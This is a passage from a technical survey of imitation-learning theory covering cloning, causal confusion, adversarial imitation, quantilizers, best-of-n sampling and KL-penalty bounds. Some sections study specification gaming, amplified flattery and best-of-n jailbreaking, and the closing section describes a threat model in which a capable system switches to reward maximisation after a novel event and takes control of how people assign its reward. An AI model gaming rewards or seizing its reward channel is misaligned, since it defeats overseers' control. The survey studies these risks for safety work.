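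Cloning succeeded at some noise levels, but a small change in the noise could make it fail. Learners that practised in the environment matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information, because they drew conclusions from the effects of their pulls rather than from the pulls themselves. Swamy and colleagues prove that such learners eventually match the expert's average score per step, even though they start without the hidden fact, provided that the history reveals it and early mistakes are recoverable.

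### Causal confusion

A learner can also see everything the demonstrator saw and still not know which part of it led to the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. On the road, it brakes only when the light is already on. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to base its braking on a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

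To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of several simple control tasks and Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. The Pong policy that saw this number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the one that didn't, but it played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, where a policy with access to the car's recent path had a better prediction score than one without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Low loss on demonstrations is therefore an unreliable sign that an imitator will act well.

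To fix this, they train one policy that can run on any subset of its inputs, try different subsets, and keep the subset that earns the highest score. Tens of trial runs removed most of the damage on two control tasks. Asking the demonstrator about situations where different subsets led to different actions also helped on those tasks, and it took far fewer questions than DAgger. It did not work on the Atari games.

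Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis. Nothing in these tasks is hidden from the learner, so they attribute the failure to limited data or a limited policy class, and say it gets worse when the learner's actions feed back into its inputs. They argue that unlimited recordings covering every situation would solve the problem for a sufficiently flexible learner. Those recordings would include many moments when the driver starts to brake before the light comes on.

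The disagreement matters because unlimited recordings would not help in the prize-and-frog case. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) cover both kinds of problem in one framework and note that a learner generally cannot recover the expert's policy without further assumptions. In their example, airline staff set prices using seasonal events that the records omit, while operating costs unknown to the staff also affect the recorded prices. The learner can partly infer the season from the history. It can filter out the cost noise if the noise is additive and stops affecting the price after a known number of steps.

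Causal confusion still affects robots. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning". They train a small module to correct a large robot model by imitating an operator who takes over when the robot makes a mistake. They prove that if the module receives the large model's proposed action as an input, training it is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, because the module can cancel the proposed action and substitute its own. They therefore withhold that input. With two hours of human data, their full method raised the success rate for inserting a plug into a socket from 10 to 53 per cent.

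### When no policy in the class fits

The learner's class of policies may be too limited to include the demonstrator's. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how closely the learner then matches the demonstrator, compared with the best policy in the class. They measure the mismatch by D², the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole trajectories. They look for a factor C (unrelated to Spencer and colleagues' ratio) such that, with enough data, the learner's D² is at most C times that of the best policy.

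For next-token prediction with the log loss, C can be of order H even when every policy gives every token a reasonable probability. If the best policy has a D² of 0.0001, the learner's D² can be around 0.01 for 100 tokens, and for 10,000 tokens it can be so large that the guarantee is meaningless.

C can be infinite if policies in the class may give zero probability to something the demonstrators do. Suppose the demonstrators lie in one answer out of 10,000, and one candidate policy copies them exactly except that it never lies. Its D² is only 0.0001, but its log loss becomes infinite as soon as one lie appears in the data. Training then favors any candidate that gives every recorded answer some probability, including the lie, even if that candidate matches the demonstrators' skill badly.

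Rohatgi and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing some of the demonstrator's probabilities into the learner's during training. This requires knowing those probabilities, which is realistic when a small model learns from a larger one but not when the demonstrators are people. The factor of order H remains, and they prove that no method that sums losses token by token can avoid it in general.

Another method keeps C constant. It compares each candidate policy with every rival on whole trajectories and chooses the one whose worst comparison is least bad. Each recording has a limited effect on the comparison, so a single recorded lie cannot rule out the honest candidate. The data therefore contain enough information for a good guarantee, but the search this method requires is impractical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep C constant, even for a simplified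 linear version of a language model.

### Matching the score instead of the distribution

The block-stacking robot would be fine if training scored only whether the tower stands. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) develop this idea for questions with many acceptable answers in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. The usual theory assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, limited class. They instead assume that the rule for scoring answers belongs to such a class, and they don't restrict how the demonstrator chooses among good answers.

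When the demonstrator is always right, assuming that the rule for which answers are correct belongs to a small class is weaker than assuming that the demonstrator's policy does. Any class of policies can be converted into a class of rules that is no larger, by replacing each policy with a rule that accepts every answer the policy might give. But even a single rule can allow infinitely many policies. If it accepts two answers to each question, a demonstrator can choose between the two with any probability, and that probability can differ from question to question.

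Maximum likelihood, the principle behind the log loss, can fail under this assumption. Suppose there are two possible rules for yes-or-no questions, one accepting only "no" and the other accepting both answers. If the first rule is the true one, every demonstration is "no", which is consistent with both rules. A learner that maximizes likelihood over every policy allowed by either rule answers "no" to the questions it has seen but may answer "yes" to all the others.

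The problem remains even if each rule has only one policy, which chooses uniformly among the answers the rule accepts. Suppose the true rule accepts 11 answers to a question and a false one accepts 10, and the only answer they share is the one the demonstrator always gives. The false rule's policy gives that answer with probability 1/10 and the true rule's with probability 1/11, so maximum likelihood selects the false rule. The learner is then right 10 per cent of the time, no matter how many demonstrations it receives. If the true rule accepts 1,001 answers and the false one 1,000, the learner is right 0.1 per cent of the time.

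These are worst cases, and a real network might generalize better. But they show that fitting correct demonstrations does not by itself ensure correct answers.

Joshi and colleagues' learner gives every possible rule a starting weight of 1. For each question, it adds up the weights of the rules that accept each possible answer and gives the answer with the highest total. It then sees a demonstration, but is not told whether its own answer was right. It deletes every rule that rejects the demonstration and doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer.

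The learner's answer had at least as much weight as the demonstration, so doubling never adds more weight than deletion removes, and the total never exceeds the number of rules, |R|. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so after M mistakes that weight is 2^M. Since this cannot exceed |R|, M is at most log₂|R|. With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it answers.

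For a fixed set of m correct demonstrations, a version that picks at random among the policies from successive rounds falls short of perfect accuracy by at most

[16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)] / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million rules and δ = 0.05, a shortfall of 1 per cent takes about 26,500 demonstrations. If the demonstrator's average score is Δ below the best possible, the learner's shortfall relative to the demonstrator is of order √(Δ log|R|/m) + log|R|/m. The number of acceptable answers does not appear in either bound. The method resembles an earlier one by Syed and Schapire, and its weakness is computation, since a direct implementation stores a weight for every rule and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

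Joshi and colleagues conclude that training should aim for good answers rather than match the demonstrators' distribution of answers. Solutions to an olympiad problem can differ in method, wording and even spacing, and any complete solution earns full marks. In the extreme case where every answer is correct, a learner can score perfectly without any data, even though it could not match the demonstrator's preferences on unseen questions however much data it had.

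### When the distribution itself matters

Some tasks call for varied answers. A programmer may ask for k programs and keep whichever passes the tests, so k copies of one program are no more useful than one. Joshi and colleagues extend their learner to this case by choosing each additional answer to satisfy rules that the earlier ones do not. All k answers to a question are then wrong at most log|R|/log(k + 1) times, where |R| is the number of rules. With a million rules and nine answers per question, that is six times. The learner varies its answers to make it more likely that one is correct, so their variety need not resemble that of the demonstrators' answers.

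Their framework has more difficulty with qualities that depend on many answers together. If a system recommends the same excellent restaurant to every visitor, each recommendation is good on its own, but the restaurant fills up. Similarly, engineers who test self-driving cars in simulated traffic need simulated drivers who speed and hesitate as often as real ones do. A rule that scores answers one at a time cannot measure how recommendations are spread across restaurants or how often drivers speed, but a policy that matches the demonstrators' distribution reproduces both.

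Calibrated uncertainty is another case. If 70 per cent of specialists would operate on a patient and 30 per cent would wait, a model that matches them recommends surgery with probability 0.7 and waiting with probability 0.3. A model trained to give one acceptable answer may recommend surgery every time, so its probabilities would not reflect the disagreement. Joshi and colleagues reply that when there is no consensus, a model should write a fuller answer that reflects its uncertainty instead of imitating a population. That would serve the patient better, but the model still has to learn the 70–30 split to describe it accurately.

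Giving up on matching the demonstrators' distribution also weakens what can be guaranteed about the learner's conduct. An exact match preserves every average score, whereas Joshi and colleagues' guarantee covers only the scoring rules in the chosen class. If those rules check only whether a program runs correctly, the learner can satisfy the guarantee and still write programs that leak passwords, even if no demonstrator ever wrote one.

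## Theory: adversarial imitation, which compares whole behaviour

Cloning compares the learner's actions with the demonstrators' one at a time, in recorded situations. Adversarial imitation lets the learner act for itself and compares what happens over its runs, such as how often a car collides or leaves the road, with what happens over the demonstrators'. It developed from methods that match a fixed list of such measurements.

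### Matching a list of averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a practical difficulty: people who drive well cannot say exactly how they trade speed against distance from the next car. They therefore assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and leave the weights w unknown. Let μ be the list of a policy's average totals, one per feature, and μ_E the demonstrator's list. A policy's average score is w·μ, which is each total times its weight, added up. If the sizes of the weights sum to at most 1, then

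|J(demonstrator) − J(learner)| = |w·(μ_E − μ)| ≤ ‖μ_E − μ‖

A learner whose list lies within a distance ε of the demonstrator's therefore scores within ε of the demonstrator, whatever the weights are.

To find such a learner, the algorithm repeats two steps. It chooses the reward weights on which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a lead of more than ε. Inferring a reward from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The inferred reward need not be correct, because the guarantee depends only on matching the feature totals.

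The number of demonstrations required grows with the number of features, not with the number of possible situations. For 15 features, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations for 95 per cent confidence that the loss is at most a tenth of a point per step. But two minutes of driving was enough in their highway simulator. One of the two researchers drove in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five, good and bad. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the human scored 0.117 on the collision feature and the learned policy 0.133.

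### Beating the demonstrator when the good features are known

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, observe that Abbeel and Ng's bound guarantees that the learner does almost as well as the demonstrator but also prevents it from doing much better. They remove this upper limit by assuming that the sign of each weight is known. A designer may know that collisions are bad and speed is good, other things being equal, without knowing how to trade one off against the other.

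They set this up as a game. The learner chooses a policy, an opponent chooses weights that are not negative and sum to 1, and the payoff is the learner's lead over the demonstrator:

v* = max over policies of min over w of w·(μ − μ_E)

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest. So v* is the largest lead any policy can hold on every feature at once. It cannot be negative, because the learner can match the demonstrator's totals. When it is positive, the learner outscores the demonstrator under any weights the designer considers possible.

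The algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and finds the best policy for those weights. It then shifts weight away from the features on which that policy did well, and repeats. The finished learner picks one of the resulting policies at random before each run. Given enough demonstrations and rounds, it scores at least J(demonstrator) + v* − ε.

Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and ignored other cars, colliding 1.1 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while the game-playing learner drove just as fast but collided 0.5 times per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash, colliding 2.23 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this too, but the game-playing learner drove at medium speed and hit nothing.

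A version of the algorithm that received no demonstrations also drove at medium speed and hit nothing, so the improvement over the bad driver came from the designer's knowledge of the features. If the designer does not know whether a feature is good, Syed and Schapire advise entering it twice, once with its sign reversed. Doing better than the demonstrator on one copy then means doing equally worse on the other, so v* falls to zero and the learner goes back to mimicking. If the designer gets a sign wrong, the learner also loses the guarantee of doing at least as well as the demonstrator.

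### Replacing the list with a discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) does not use a list of features. A neural network called the discriminator receives a situation and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator. Let p(s,a) be the share of the demonstrator's steps that consist of taking action a in situation s, q(s,a) the same share for the learner, and d(s,a) the discriminator's estimate.

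Each round of training starts with the learner running in its environment. The discriminator's parameters then change so as to increase

Σ p(s,a) log d(s,a) + Σ q(s,a) log [1 − d(s,a)]

which is the ordinary objective for a classifier with two classes. Next, the learner's policy changes so as to decrease the same quantity. Its actions affect which situations come later, and the learner has no formula for that effect, so this step uses reinforcement learning with a reward such as −log(1 − d). A step earns more the more it resembles the demonstrator's. Ho and Ermon also add a small bonus for randomness, which the following calculation leaves out.

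For any one pair (s,a), the best estimate maximizes p log d + q log(1 − d), which gives d = p/(p + q). Putting this back into the objective turns it into

Σ p log [p/(p + q)] + Σ q log [q/(p + q)] = 2 JS(p, q) − 2 log 2

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to their midpoint (p + q)/2. It is zero only when p and q are equal and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Against an ideal discriminator, the learner is therefore reducing a distance between two distributions, as in cloning, but these distributions include the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. When the two distributions match, d is one half everywhere, and any score summed over steps has the same average under both.

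Real training may not converge. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano warns that the learner and classifier can cycle indefinitely if the classifier is trained only against the learner's current strategy. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm avoids this by comparing the demonstrator with all of the learner's earlier policies.

### When this avoids compounding error

*Of Moments and Matching* provides the main guarantee. Suppose the discriminator can represent the true reward, and let ε be the largest per-step difference it can find between the learner's runs and the demonstrator's. Swamy and colleagues prove that the learner's loss over H steps is then at most of order εH. The corresponding bound for methods that use only recordings is of order εH². The paper also gives examples in which each kind of method's loss reaches the order of its bound.

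The two bounds measure ε differently, which explains much of the gap between them. The earlier learner, which slips with probability 0.001 per step and never recovers, looks 99.9 per cent right in the recorded situations, but over 1,000 steps it spends about 37 per cent of its time in situations the demonstrator never reaches. A discriminator that compares runs can detect this difference, which gives training a strong signal to remove the slip, whereas under cloning the same policy would already look almost perfect.

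Reaching a small ε is correspondingly harder and takes practice. The learner has to make mistakes to produce the evidence for correcting them, possibly many times, because each change in the discriminator changes the reward and requires more reinforcement learning. But unlike DAgger, GAIL does not need a demonstrator it can query, so it suits tasks with a good simulator and few available experts.

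*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) tries to reduce the practice needed by training both the policy and the reward on demonstrations before interaction begins. This matters most where practice is costly or risky, but cloning from good recordings may still be the better choice in those settings, particularly since Foster and colleagues showed that cloning's error need not compound.

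### Spreading out and settling

When a learner cannot match its demonstrators, the choice of divergence determines which errors it makes. Suppose drivers approach an obstacle one metre wide. Half pass with their vehicle's centre an average of one metre to the left of the obstacle's centre, and half an average of one metre to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in each group. The learner can only draw positions from a single bell curve. In the table, p is the drivers' distribution, q is the learner's, and a hit is a position within half a metre of the obstacle's centre.

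| Learner's bell curve | Hits the obstacle | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on the obstacle, s.d. 1.02 m | 38% | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| Centred on the right-hand path, s.d. 0.2 m | 0.6% | 24.3 | 0.69 |

Cloning minimizes KL(p‖q), which heavily penalizes the learner for missing paths the drivers take. The best fit therefore spreads over both paths and hits the obstacle in 38 per cent of trials, compared with 0.6 per cent for the drivers. The reverse order, KL(q‖p), penalizes the learner for going where the drivers rarely go, so the best fit settles on one path and drives as safely as they do.

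Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, show how to get the reverse order from a discriminator by using log d − log(1 − d) as the reward. With an ideal discriminator, this reward equals log(p/q), and its average over the learner's own behaviour is −KL(q‖p). GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between the two orders and treats p and q alike.

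The order of the arguments in the KL divergence also affects how the learner behaves. Under KL(q‖p), the penalty for dropping a habit found in 5 per cent of demonstrations is only 0.05 nats, while the penalty for doing anything the demonstrators never do is infinite. For a designer who wants to remove the demonstrators' vices without adding new ones, this is better than the log loss, which penalises dropping a habit more heavily than adding one.

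But a learner copies whatever it can reproduce, which may be the worst part of the demonstrators' behaviour. The robot that could only copy people's failures at stacking blocks is the closest match by Jensen–Shannon divergence, as it was by KL(q‖p). Copying only part of the behaviour also loses variety. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list trouble with demonstrations that mix several strategies as a key limitation of GAIL, and describe later versions that identify the strategies and learn them separately.

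### What the discriminator cannot detect

In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano writes that imitating whole trajectories can in principle make the learner roughly as good as the expert "simultaneously for every notion of 'good,'" as long as the classifier can learn to tell better trajectories from worse ones. His example is a board game, where a classifier may easily distinguish a winning sequence of moves from a losing one but be unable to distinguish a good move from a bad one, so a learner trained on single moves would have no comparable guarantee.

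If a discriminator can't tell the learner's runs from the demonstrators', that is only weak evidence that they match. On an equal mix of the two, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of runs. If a particular classifier is right 51 per cent of the time, TV is at least 0.02. It could be much larger, because a better classifier might detect differences this one missed.

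Rare events are hard to detect even for a good classifier. If the learner deletes a database in one run out of 10,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 practice runs contain no deletion. The infinite penalty for new behaviour then never applies. The bound for cloning had the same weakness with rare events.

Differences that the discriminator does detect can push the learner towards human flaws. Suppose people make an arithmetic slip in 5 per cent of their solutions and the learner in 1 per cent. Under the reward log(p/q), where p is the human frequency and q the learner's, a solution with a slip receives log 5, or 1.6, and a clean one receives −0.04. Training therefore raises the learner's error rate to 5 per cent. Christiano says Abbeel and Ng's method will reproduce "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration and never outperform the expert. A more powerful discriminator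 only makes the learner reproduce more quirks.

Christiano also describes how a learner can fail by trying to copy something it cannot do. In his example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot manage. The classifier learns to label any player who collects a star as human, so the learner spends its time chasing stars and scores few points, though it could have matched the human's score. His remedy is for the human to inspect the classifier, stop collecting stars and demonstrate again, repeating the process until the demonstrations contain only behaviour that the learner can also produce. He concedes that this will usually be much harder than in the example, since the human and the learner may play in quite different ways.

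### Why a learned reward can help a language model

For a language model, practice runs cost only computation. The usual reason for them is weaker, though. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that practice teaches a learner to recover from mistakes, while a language model cannot take back a token once written. (A model that reasons at length can write a correction, which gives the argument back some of its force.)

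More generally, it is puzzling that learning a reward model would help at all, because the reward model is computed from the data and so cannot contain information the data lacked. The model's own samples add none either. Swamy and colleagues prove a strict version of this for preference data, in which people choose between two answers. If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of scoring functions, and optimization is perfect, then learning a reward and maximizing it (with a bonus for randomness) gives the same policy as fitting the data directly. They prove a similar result for demonstrations, using a simplified version of SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer the demonstrator's answers to its own. Its average update is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning.

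In practice the two-stage method usually works better. Swamy and colleagues ran controlled experiments on summarization and found evidence against several explanations, including that the method merely stays closer to the starting model or can use more varied data. They favour the explanation that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. A few rules are enough to recognize a correctly completed sudoku, while a procedure for completing one is much longer. A limited set of solved puzzles may therefore be enough to learn the rules but not the procedure. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by some simple rule, rather than all policies.

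On this account, the learned reward reduces the data needed by ruling out complicated policies, much as Joshi and colleagues' small class of scoring rules did. The account gives no reason to expect an advantage over cloning when judging an answer is as hard as writing it, as may be the case for a subtly misleading argument.

### Results with language models

Sun and van der Schaar tested rewards learned from answers that GPT-4 had written, about 25,600 for a harmlessness task and 42,700 for a helpfulness task. A discriminator trained to separate GPT-4's answers from those of the small model they wanted to improve can succeed by relying on irrelevant differences, such as verb choice or formatting. To reduce these differences, they first fine-tuned the small model on GPT-4's answers, then trained the reward model to separate the small model's answers before fine-tuning from its answers after.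 This also avoided repeated adversarial rounds, which they consider unstable and computationally demanding.

They used the reward to choose the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model. With GPT-4 as judge, the chosen answers beat ordinary ones in 68 per cent of harmlessness comparisons and lost in 18 per cent. For helpfulness, they won 93 per cent and lost 3. Against answers chosen by a reward model trained on human preferences, they won 42 per cent and lost 23 on harmlessness, but won 32 and lost 38 on helpfulness. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so these figures partly measure how closely the answers resemble GPT-4's.

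Two later methods need no separate reward model. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned model already contains a reward for each token. Its method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, scores a token by its log probability under the fully fine-tuned model minus its log probability under a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning to the same prompts. The resulting models beat the versions that were only fine-tuned in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons on three benchmarks, with GPT-4o as judge. Without the halfway copy, the reward favours short answers, because it is a raw sum of log probabilities, which are never positive. Win rates in that case fell to between 40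 and 51 per cent.

*Self-Rewarding PPO*, by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), compares the fine-tuned model with the original base model instead, and uses the comparison to reward whole answers. Because the reward applies to any prompt, the reinforcement learning could use prompts without demonstrations. The average over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 to 32.4 for Mistral-7B, while continuing the fine-tuning lowered it to 24.2. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy at following instructions rose from 28 to 41 per cent, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions with written reasoning fell from 26 to 18 per cent. Zhang and colleagues caution that the reward generalizes poorly if the base model is weak or the demonstrations are of low quality.

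Both rewards favour whatever fine-tuning made more common, even after the model matches the demonstrators. Suppose 10 per cent of the base model's answers flatter the user, and fine-tuning raises this to the demonstrators' own rate of 30 per cent. If reinforcement learning fully optimizes the log ratio between the two models, with a KL penalty of β = 0.5 towards the fine-tuned one, 86 per cent of answers will flatter. Real training stops well short of that, but it still amplifies whatever fine-tuning increased, whether accuracy or flattery. The method can therefore take a model above the ceiling that an exact match would impose, or below the floor.

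The newest work again trains the discriminator alongside the policy. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a model learns to reason using only questions and expert answers. It writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a critic learns to distinguish that answer from the expert's. Reinforcement learning trains both. The critic also reasons before it judges, which should help it detect more than differences in style. The method is meant for tasks where no program can check the answer, so there is no automatic check for flaws the critic misses.

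*Right in the Right Way* (2026) keeps the program that checks answers and adds a discriminator that rewards closeness to the demonstrations. It contrasts this with matching a fixed set of feature statistics, which is close to what Abbeel and Ng did. The checker can reward correct answers that no demonstrator found, while the discriminator encourages the model to answer in the way the demonstrators did. Skill is therefore not capped at the demonstrators' level, but preserving conduct that the checker does not measure depends on how well the discriminator detects departures from it.

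## Theory: improving on the demonstrators while staying close to them

Developers who optimize a model beyond imitation can limit how far it moves from its base policy. If the base policy causes some harm with probability p, a useful limit would keep the probability of that harm after optimization below a known multiple of p, even if the score being optimized rewards the harm.

### Sampling from the best fraction

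Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) starts from the actions people might take, ranks them by a score, and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by how likely people are to take it. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose announcement *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. When q = 1, the system purely imitates people. As q falls towards zero, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action a person might take.

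Every action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest disappear. Let γ(a) be the probability that people take action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does, and c(a) the harm the action causes, which cannot be negative. Then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

Expected harm rises at most tenfold for q = 0.1 and a hundredfold for q = 0.01, whether or not the score accounts for that harm. If people solve a problem in one attempt out of 1,000 and solutions get the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 solves it every time and multiplies expected harm by at most 1,000. If people would succeed only once in a billion attempts, the limit rises to a billion and the guarantee is of little use.

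Taylor proved that no other strategy earns a higher score than a quantilizer for the same worst-case harm, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the result. An adversary can assign hidden harm to any actions, provided that the demonstrators' average harm is at most k. The adversary does the most damage by assigning all of it to the action whose probability the strategy has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is 1/q, the strategy's average harm is k/q. A quantilizer makes the most of this limit by raising the probability of all its chosen actions by the same factor. If a strategy takes even one action the demonstrators never take, its worst-case harm is unlimited.

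The guarantee weakens if people also do good that the score does not measure. Suppose this hidden good is worth up to c per action. With q = 0.1, the good in the discarded 90 per cent of actions can offset harm in the top 10 per cent, so the worst-case loss grows by 9c. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, while the real aim was to travel far without falling. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the top-scoring human runs. They beat plain optimization, which exploited the flawed score, in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two games, including the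 only one the theorem covered. A trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one, and a q of 0.01 leaves about 38 of the 3,835 hopping runs to learn from.

Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes separately each day with q = 0.1, a particular ten-day course of action can become 10^10 times as likely as it was among people. Quantilizing once over complete ten-day plans limits the increase to a factor of ten.

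### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to the same prompt and a scorer picks one. The scorer can pick a harmful answer only if the model wrote at least one. If each answer independently has probability p of being harmful, the probability that the scorer picks a harmful one is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is never more than np. The probability equals 1 − (1 − p)^n if the scorer prefers harmful answers to all others.

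*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of best-of-n's answers when no two answers tie. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draft scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n. This is at most n times the base policy's probability of y, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Within that limit, the quantilizer does slightly better. With many possible answers, its choice for q = 0.1 averages the 95th percentile of the base policy's answers, while the best of ten drafts averages the 91st. But best-of-n can be run without knowing where the top tenth begins.

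Researchers had often treated the KL divergence from best-of-n to the base policy as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is very improbable, as is usual for long texts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a wider family, the Rényi divergences, which can give more weight to large increases in probability. The bound for the strictest of these is log n, which again means that no answer becomes more than n times as likely.

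Best-of-n often gains more reward for a given KL divergence than reinforcement learning does, but it requires generating n answers for every one used. Lowering the sampling temperature also concentrates a model's answers, and it needs no scorer. Beirami and colleagues note that attackers have used best-of-n to break models' safety training. Someone who can request 1,000 answers and keep the worst is up to 1,000 times as likely to get a harmful one as someone who requests a single answer.

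### What a KL limit allows

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β by differentiating the objective with respect to the probability of each answer y. With r for the reward, π for the new policy and π₀ for the base policy, the optimum satisfies

r(y) − β [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for π(y) gives the formula behind the email example, π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), rescaled. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from π to this optimum. The optimized model is therefore still matching a distribution, but one that the reward has tilted.

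If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilt multiplies any answer's probability by at most exp(1/β). This limit is about 7 for β = 0.5, 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 485 million for β = 0.05, so a modest decrease in β can make the bound too loose to be useful.

Developers also describe the limit as a budget, the total KL divergence the new policy may have. If a harm has probability p under the base policy and a under the new one, then

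KL ≥ a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − p)]

and a policy that changes nothing except how often the harm occurs needs exactly this much. Take a harm with p equal to one in a million. A budget of 0.08 nats is enough to raise it to 1 per cent, 1.1 nats to 10 per cent, and about 6.2 nats to one half. The table compares this with the other two methods at the same divergence.

| Method, at 6.2 nats | Largest multiple of p | Highest possible rate of the harm |
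|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2% | 490 | 0.05% |
| Best of about 1,340 drafts | 1,340 | 0.13% |
| Any policy within the KL budget | 500,000 | 50% |

The difference arises because KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, over the answers the new policy gives. The quantilizer raises the probability of every answer it gives by the same factor. The policy in the last row raises the probability of harmful answers by a factor of 500,000, whose logarithm is 13.1, and halves the probability of everything else, which contributes −0.7. The average is 6.2. Reinforcement learning would produce this policy if harmful answers earned a reward of 1, all others earned 0, and β were about 0.072. A KL figure therefore gives little assurance about rare harms unless one also knows which method produced it.

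All three rows are for a scorer that favours harmful answers. If the scorer instead reliably ranks them at the bottom, they become rarer under every method.

### When the base policy is only a model of people

The bounds so far limit harm to a multiple of the base policy's rate, but designers would rather have a bound based on the rate of the people it imitates. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show why they can't get one this way. Imitation keeps the KL divergence from people to the base policy small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from the new policy to the base policy small, but neither limits the divergence from the new policy to people. Suppose people never send a threatening email in some situation, and the base policy gives it a probability of 1 per cent, an error that the log loss hardly penalises. Reinforcement learning can then make the system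 send threats half the time with a divergence of 1.6 nats from the base policy, while its divergence from people is infinite.

Better training would lower that 1 per cent in familiar situations. In new ones, a careful predictor has to assign some probability to behaviour that isn't in its data, because the data don't rule it out. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computable policy the demonstrators might have and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any policy that fits the records has an altered version that starts maximizing reward once some event E has happened. If E has never happened, both versions fit the records equally well, and the altered version gets less weight only because its program is longer.

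If the instruction takes 100 bits, the predictor still gives the switch a probability of at least 2^−100 when E occurs. A policy that makes the switch therefore uses about 69 nats of its KL budget once, no matter how long it runs afterward. Averaged over a million actions, that is 0.00007 nats per action, which would look like almost perfect imitation.

More demonstrations barely help. As more of the simplest events occur in them, E has to be something slightly harder to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

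The theorem is a safety problem only if a near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it would be dangerous with a very capable system, which might secure the highest reward by taking control of how people assign it. Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. They prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward can become more likely, even if the base policy copies people perfectly. With a limit of 0.01, one run in 100 could end in a catastrophe that no person would ever cause. A finite KL divergence from the people themselves would rule that out.

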